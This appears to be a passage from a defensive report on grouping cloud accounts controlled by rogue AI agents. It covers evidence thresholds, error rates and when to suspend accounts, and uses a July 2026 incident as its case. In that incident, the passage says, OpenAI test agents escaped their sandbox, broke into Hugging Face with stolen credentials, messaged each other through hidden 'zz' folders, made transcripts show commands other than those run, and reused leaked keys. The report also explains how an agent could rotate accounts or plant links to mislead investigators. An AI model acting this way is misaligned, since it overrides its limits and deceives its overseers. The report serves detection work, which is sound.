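Requiring two independent kinds of evidence for each link reduces the number of unrelated accounts that are grouped together. Suppose that, among a million accounts, a shared card and a shared private SSH key each falsely match one unrelated pair in 10,000. Either one alone would give each account about 100 false links and merge nearly all the accounts into one group. Requiring both would reduce the false match rate to one pair in 100 million, leaving about 5,000 false links in total.

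The stricter rule also misses most true links, but the remaining links can still hold a group together. If the agent's accounts share each detail in 30% of pairs, they share both in 9%, and each of the 200 accounts would still have about 18 links to others. If the agent rotates these details so well that only 1% of pairs share both, each account would have about two links. Around 160 of the 200 would stay in one group, and the rest would split off. Real links are less evenly spread than this calculation assumes, so copies that fund themselves could split off sooner.

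Both kinds of evidence must connect the same two accounts. A card that links account A to B and a key that links B to C don't satisfy the rule. The two kinds must also have separate causes, since one gateway can give its customers the same address and connection fingerprint.

It also helps to show shared resources as separate nodes in the graph. The investigator can then easily spot a gateway linked to 440 accounts, remove it, and check which accounts remain connected. If the agent's 40 accounts stay connected through a shared treasury while the 400 strangers' accounts separate, only the gateway linked the strangers' accounts to the agent's.

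### How often such groups would be wrong

There seem to be no published error rates for grouping cloud accounts by controller. The nearest figures measure other things. Facebook's 99% for SynchroTrap is the share of accounts it flagged that were malicious, and the 69% for Bitcoin wallets is the share of their addresses that one rule could find.

A host could measure its own error rates on companies that openly run many accounts, by hiding the ownership records and checking whether the method recovers them. It would have to state whether it counted accounts or pairs of accounts. If a method finds all 200 of an agent's accounts but adds 50 unrelated ones, 80% of the accounts in the group are correct, but only 64% of the pairs. If it splits the 200 into groups of 120 and 80, neither group contains an unrelated account, but the method has missed 48% of the true pairs. The test would understate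 how often the method splits a rogue agent's accounts, since honest companies have no reason to rotate their cards or keys.

### How two companies found that they had the same case

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case in which separate investigators combined their evidence about AI agents. While taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems.

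Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company had recorded more than 17,000 events and identified the credentials the attacker had touched. The company didn't know which model was responsible, or even whether it was hosted. According to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, the security team soon realised from the number of simultaneous attempts that this was not an ordinary human attack. The team could infer the kind of attacker from this evidence, but not who was running it.

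OpenAI had the rest of the evidence. On 19 July, one of its monitoring tools flagged unusual API calls, but nobody yet connected them with Hugging Face. Its staff then traced the agents' files to an account at a storage company that OpenAI's technical report calls Organization 1. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among those files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the hostname of OpenAI's internal package server, Artifactory.

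Those three matches may not have been independent. The agents had left files in the Organization 1 account where anyone could read them, so a second attacker might have found several of these details in one place. Activity logs gave firmer evidence, because copied files could explain a shared password much more easily than a long series of matching actions. The agents had launched the attack from a machine that a customer rented from the cloud company Modal. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's account of recovering agent logs from that machine and matching them with its own. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

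The two companies made the connection four days after Hugging Face's disclosure and a week after the attack ended. An agent that replaced its accounts every six hours would have done so 28 times in that week. Chocron and colleagues observe that the attack traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify OpenAI as the company responsible.

### Counting the agents

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but some discovered that they could leave messages by creating folders in Artifactory with names that began with "zz". METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff members and a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices and worked out how many agents took part.

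OpenAI searched the agents' transcripts for the name of that part of Artifactory followed by "zz" and found 1,196. METR's figure of roughly 1,200 communicating agents is based on this search. To find the agents that joined the attack, METR had GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript and flag any attempt to break into Hugging Face or to prepare for it, which identified about 700 agents.

An earlier search had missed most of the activity. OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain. METR drew 100 random messages from the shared board and tried to identify their authors. Of the 15 messages that concerned the attack, it could trace only three to an agent in the set. That sample is too small for a precise estimate, and the true share could be anywhere from about 4% to 48%. OpenAI repeated the check with around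 300 messages, and the two organisations concluded that the set held roughly 30% of the activity. With a larger set of transcripts, METR traced 99 of 100 messages to a likely author.

Investigators of a rogue population could use the same check. If they find the server where copies exchange messages, or the wallet used to pay their cloud bills, they can randomly sample 100 messages or payments and count how many lead to accounts already in the group. If only 30 do, about 70% of the activity comes from accounts they haven't linked. The share of accounts they've missed may differ, because busier accounts appear in the sample more often.

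The agents also ran on two different models. GPT-5.6 Sol ran 122 of the 1,196 and an unreleased research model ran the rest, so grouping by model would have left out about a tenth of them. OpenAI had started each agent separately, so none descended from another, and they became a group by communicating.

This case was much easier than linking accounts scattered across many hosts would be. METR could read what each agent did and much of its reasoning, and OpenAI could search its own transcripts with a single phrase. Hosts would start without a list of agents, and many couldn't read their customers' files. Even with its advantages, METR used about $400,000 worth of model queries. The AI agents that did most of its analysis missed data and invented differences between datasets, and METR took some time to notice.

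They might also never hear of earlier incidents whose indicators they could search for. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, citing NBC News, reports that a California lawsuit alleges OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents but made only 27 public.

### Innocent accounts and planted links

The July attack used some accounts belonging to people who had no part in it. The agents found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset, stored files in an Organization 1 customer's account and took over the Modal customer's machine. One agent chose one of the stolen Hugging Face credentials because the account looked well established and so seemed more likely to get access to a dataset. A graph that treated every account in the attack as the agents' own would have included these customers.

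An agent could also exploit chaining deliberately to mislead investigators. Suppose it sends a small payment from its treasury to a company with 5,000 cloud accounts. If the hosts count incoming payments as links, the suspected group grows by 5,000 accounts, and no host could suspend them all. Investigators can prevent this by linking accounts only through actions that require a secret, such as spending from the same wallet.

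More evidence doesn't help if the agent can plant all of it. Suppose the agent frames ten honest customers by copying every detail that investigators compare. The agent's 199 unconfirmed accounts then look the same as the ten framed ones, so an account that matches perfectly has at most a 95% chance of belonging to the agent. Comparing another detail will improve that figure only if the agent can't copy it.

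The agents in the July attack developed ways to make a transcript show one command while the machine ran another. METR found such substitutions in about 7% of the transcripts. The ones it found were small, obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. These substitutions are another reason to check records from an agent's own machine against the host's logs.

### Lost copies and old evidence

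A copy that lost contact with the others in March shares their memory only up to March. Investigators can label each line in the graph as evidence of descent or of current control, and date it, to show that the copy belongs to the lineage but not to the current population. Hosts don't need to find the lost copy before suspending the population, but they should keep looking for it because it could start a new population.

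Files left behind by one group of agents can make a later, separate group look like part of the first. On 19 July, agents in another OpenAI test run, which used a different model, found a signing key and code that the earlier agents had left in a readable part of Artifactory. They used both to regain administrator access. An investigator who saw only the shared key and code could have concluded that a single group had been active throughout. A shared secret key is therefore weaker evidence that accounts belong to the same group if its owner left it where others could find it.

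Similar behaviour by agents from the same laboratory doesn't prove a connection either. In May, other OpenAI agents used exposed Hugging Face credentials to create a repository on the site, but OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack.

Most matches also become weaker evidence with time. Suppose two of an agent's accounts have a 40% chance of using the same gateway address on the same day, and that chance halves for every ten days between the two uses. If unrelated accounts share the address in one pair in 1,000, a match has a likelihood ratio of 400 on the same day, 100 after 20 days and about 6 after 60 days. A match can even be misleading if the gateway's host gives the address to a new customer between the two uses.

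Investigators should still keep expired indicators, with the dates they were in use. The credentials that first connected the two investigations in July no longer worked, because Hugging Face had replaced them. If it had also deleted its record of them, OpenAI's question might not have revealed the connection.

### When to monitor and when to suspend

Applied to accounts, Fellegi and Sunter's method sorts pairs into links, non-links and an undecided set between them. *Scaling Bayesian Probabilistic Record Linkage with Post-Hoc Blocking* (2019) notes their proof that this rule keeps the undecided set as small as possible for the error rates the user has chosen. A host can monitor the undecided accounts while it looks for better evidence.

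How much evidence an action needs depends on how much harm each possible error would do. Suppose acting against an honest customer does harm F, leaving an agent's account alone does harm M, and the account is the agent's with probability p. Acting then does an average harm of (1 − p)F, and not acting does pM, so acting does less harm on average when p is above F/(F + M). The table uses illustrative values for F and M and the odds of 1 to 5,000 from the first example.

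| Action | F | M | Probability needed | Combined ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor the account more closely | $50 | $2,000 | 2.4% | 125 |
| Limit its spending and ask for identification | $500 | $2,000 | 20% | 1,250 |
| Suspend it | $20,000 | $2,000 | 91% | 50,000 |

In the first example, the host would suspend the account at a ratio of 513,000, only monitor it at 285, and do nothing at 95. Testing for dependence can therefore change the host's decision.

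The thresholds fall when the agent is doing more damage. If leaving its account alone would cost $200,000, suspension makes sense at a probability of only 9%. At that probability, about ten of every eleven suspended customers would be honest, so a host should look for a way to lower F. A short pause that preserves the customer's data does much less harm than closing the account.

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that when a monitor raises an alarm about OpenAI's own agents, responders must now pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Earlier, on 27 June, OpenAI staff had traced suspicious network scans to agents in an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop the run. The break-in at Hugging Face began two weeks later. A cloud host would reasonably ask for more evidence than a laboratory pausing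 its own tests, because the host could be cutting off a paying customer.

Errors add up when hosts suspend a whole group of accounts. If each of 200 accounts has a 97% chance of being the agent's, about six probably belong to honest customers. Requiring stronger evidence would spare some of those customers but could leave a copy of the agent running that rebuilds the rest. Hosts can reduce both risks by suspending the accounts with strong evidence against them and briefly pausing the doubtful ones at the same time. A paused copy can't open new accounts while investigators check it.

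### Who controls the group

Governments may need to know who is responsible for an attack, as well as which accounts belong together. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise at the research organisation RAND. Participants played senior US security officials advising the president on a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue agent or someone else, so fast attribution emerged as a key need. Many also doubted that current capabilities would be enough to respond to such an attack.

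The exercise recorded what participants wanted to know but didn't test whether investigators could find out. A correct account graph would show investigators that thousands of attacks had one controller, but not whether that controller was a government, a criminal or an AI agent acting alone.
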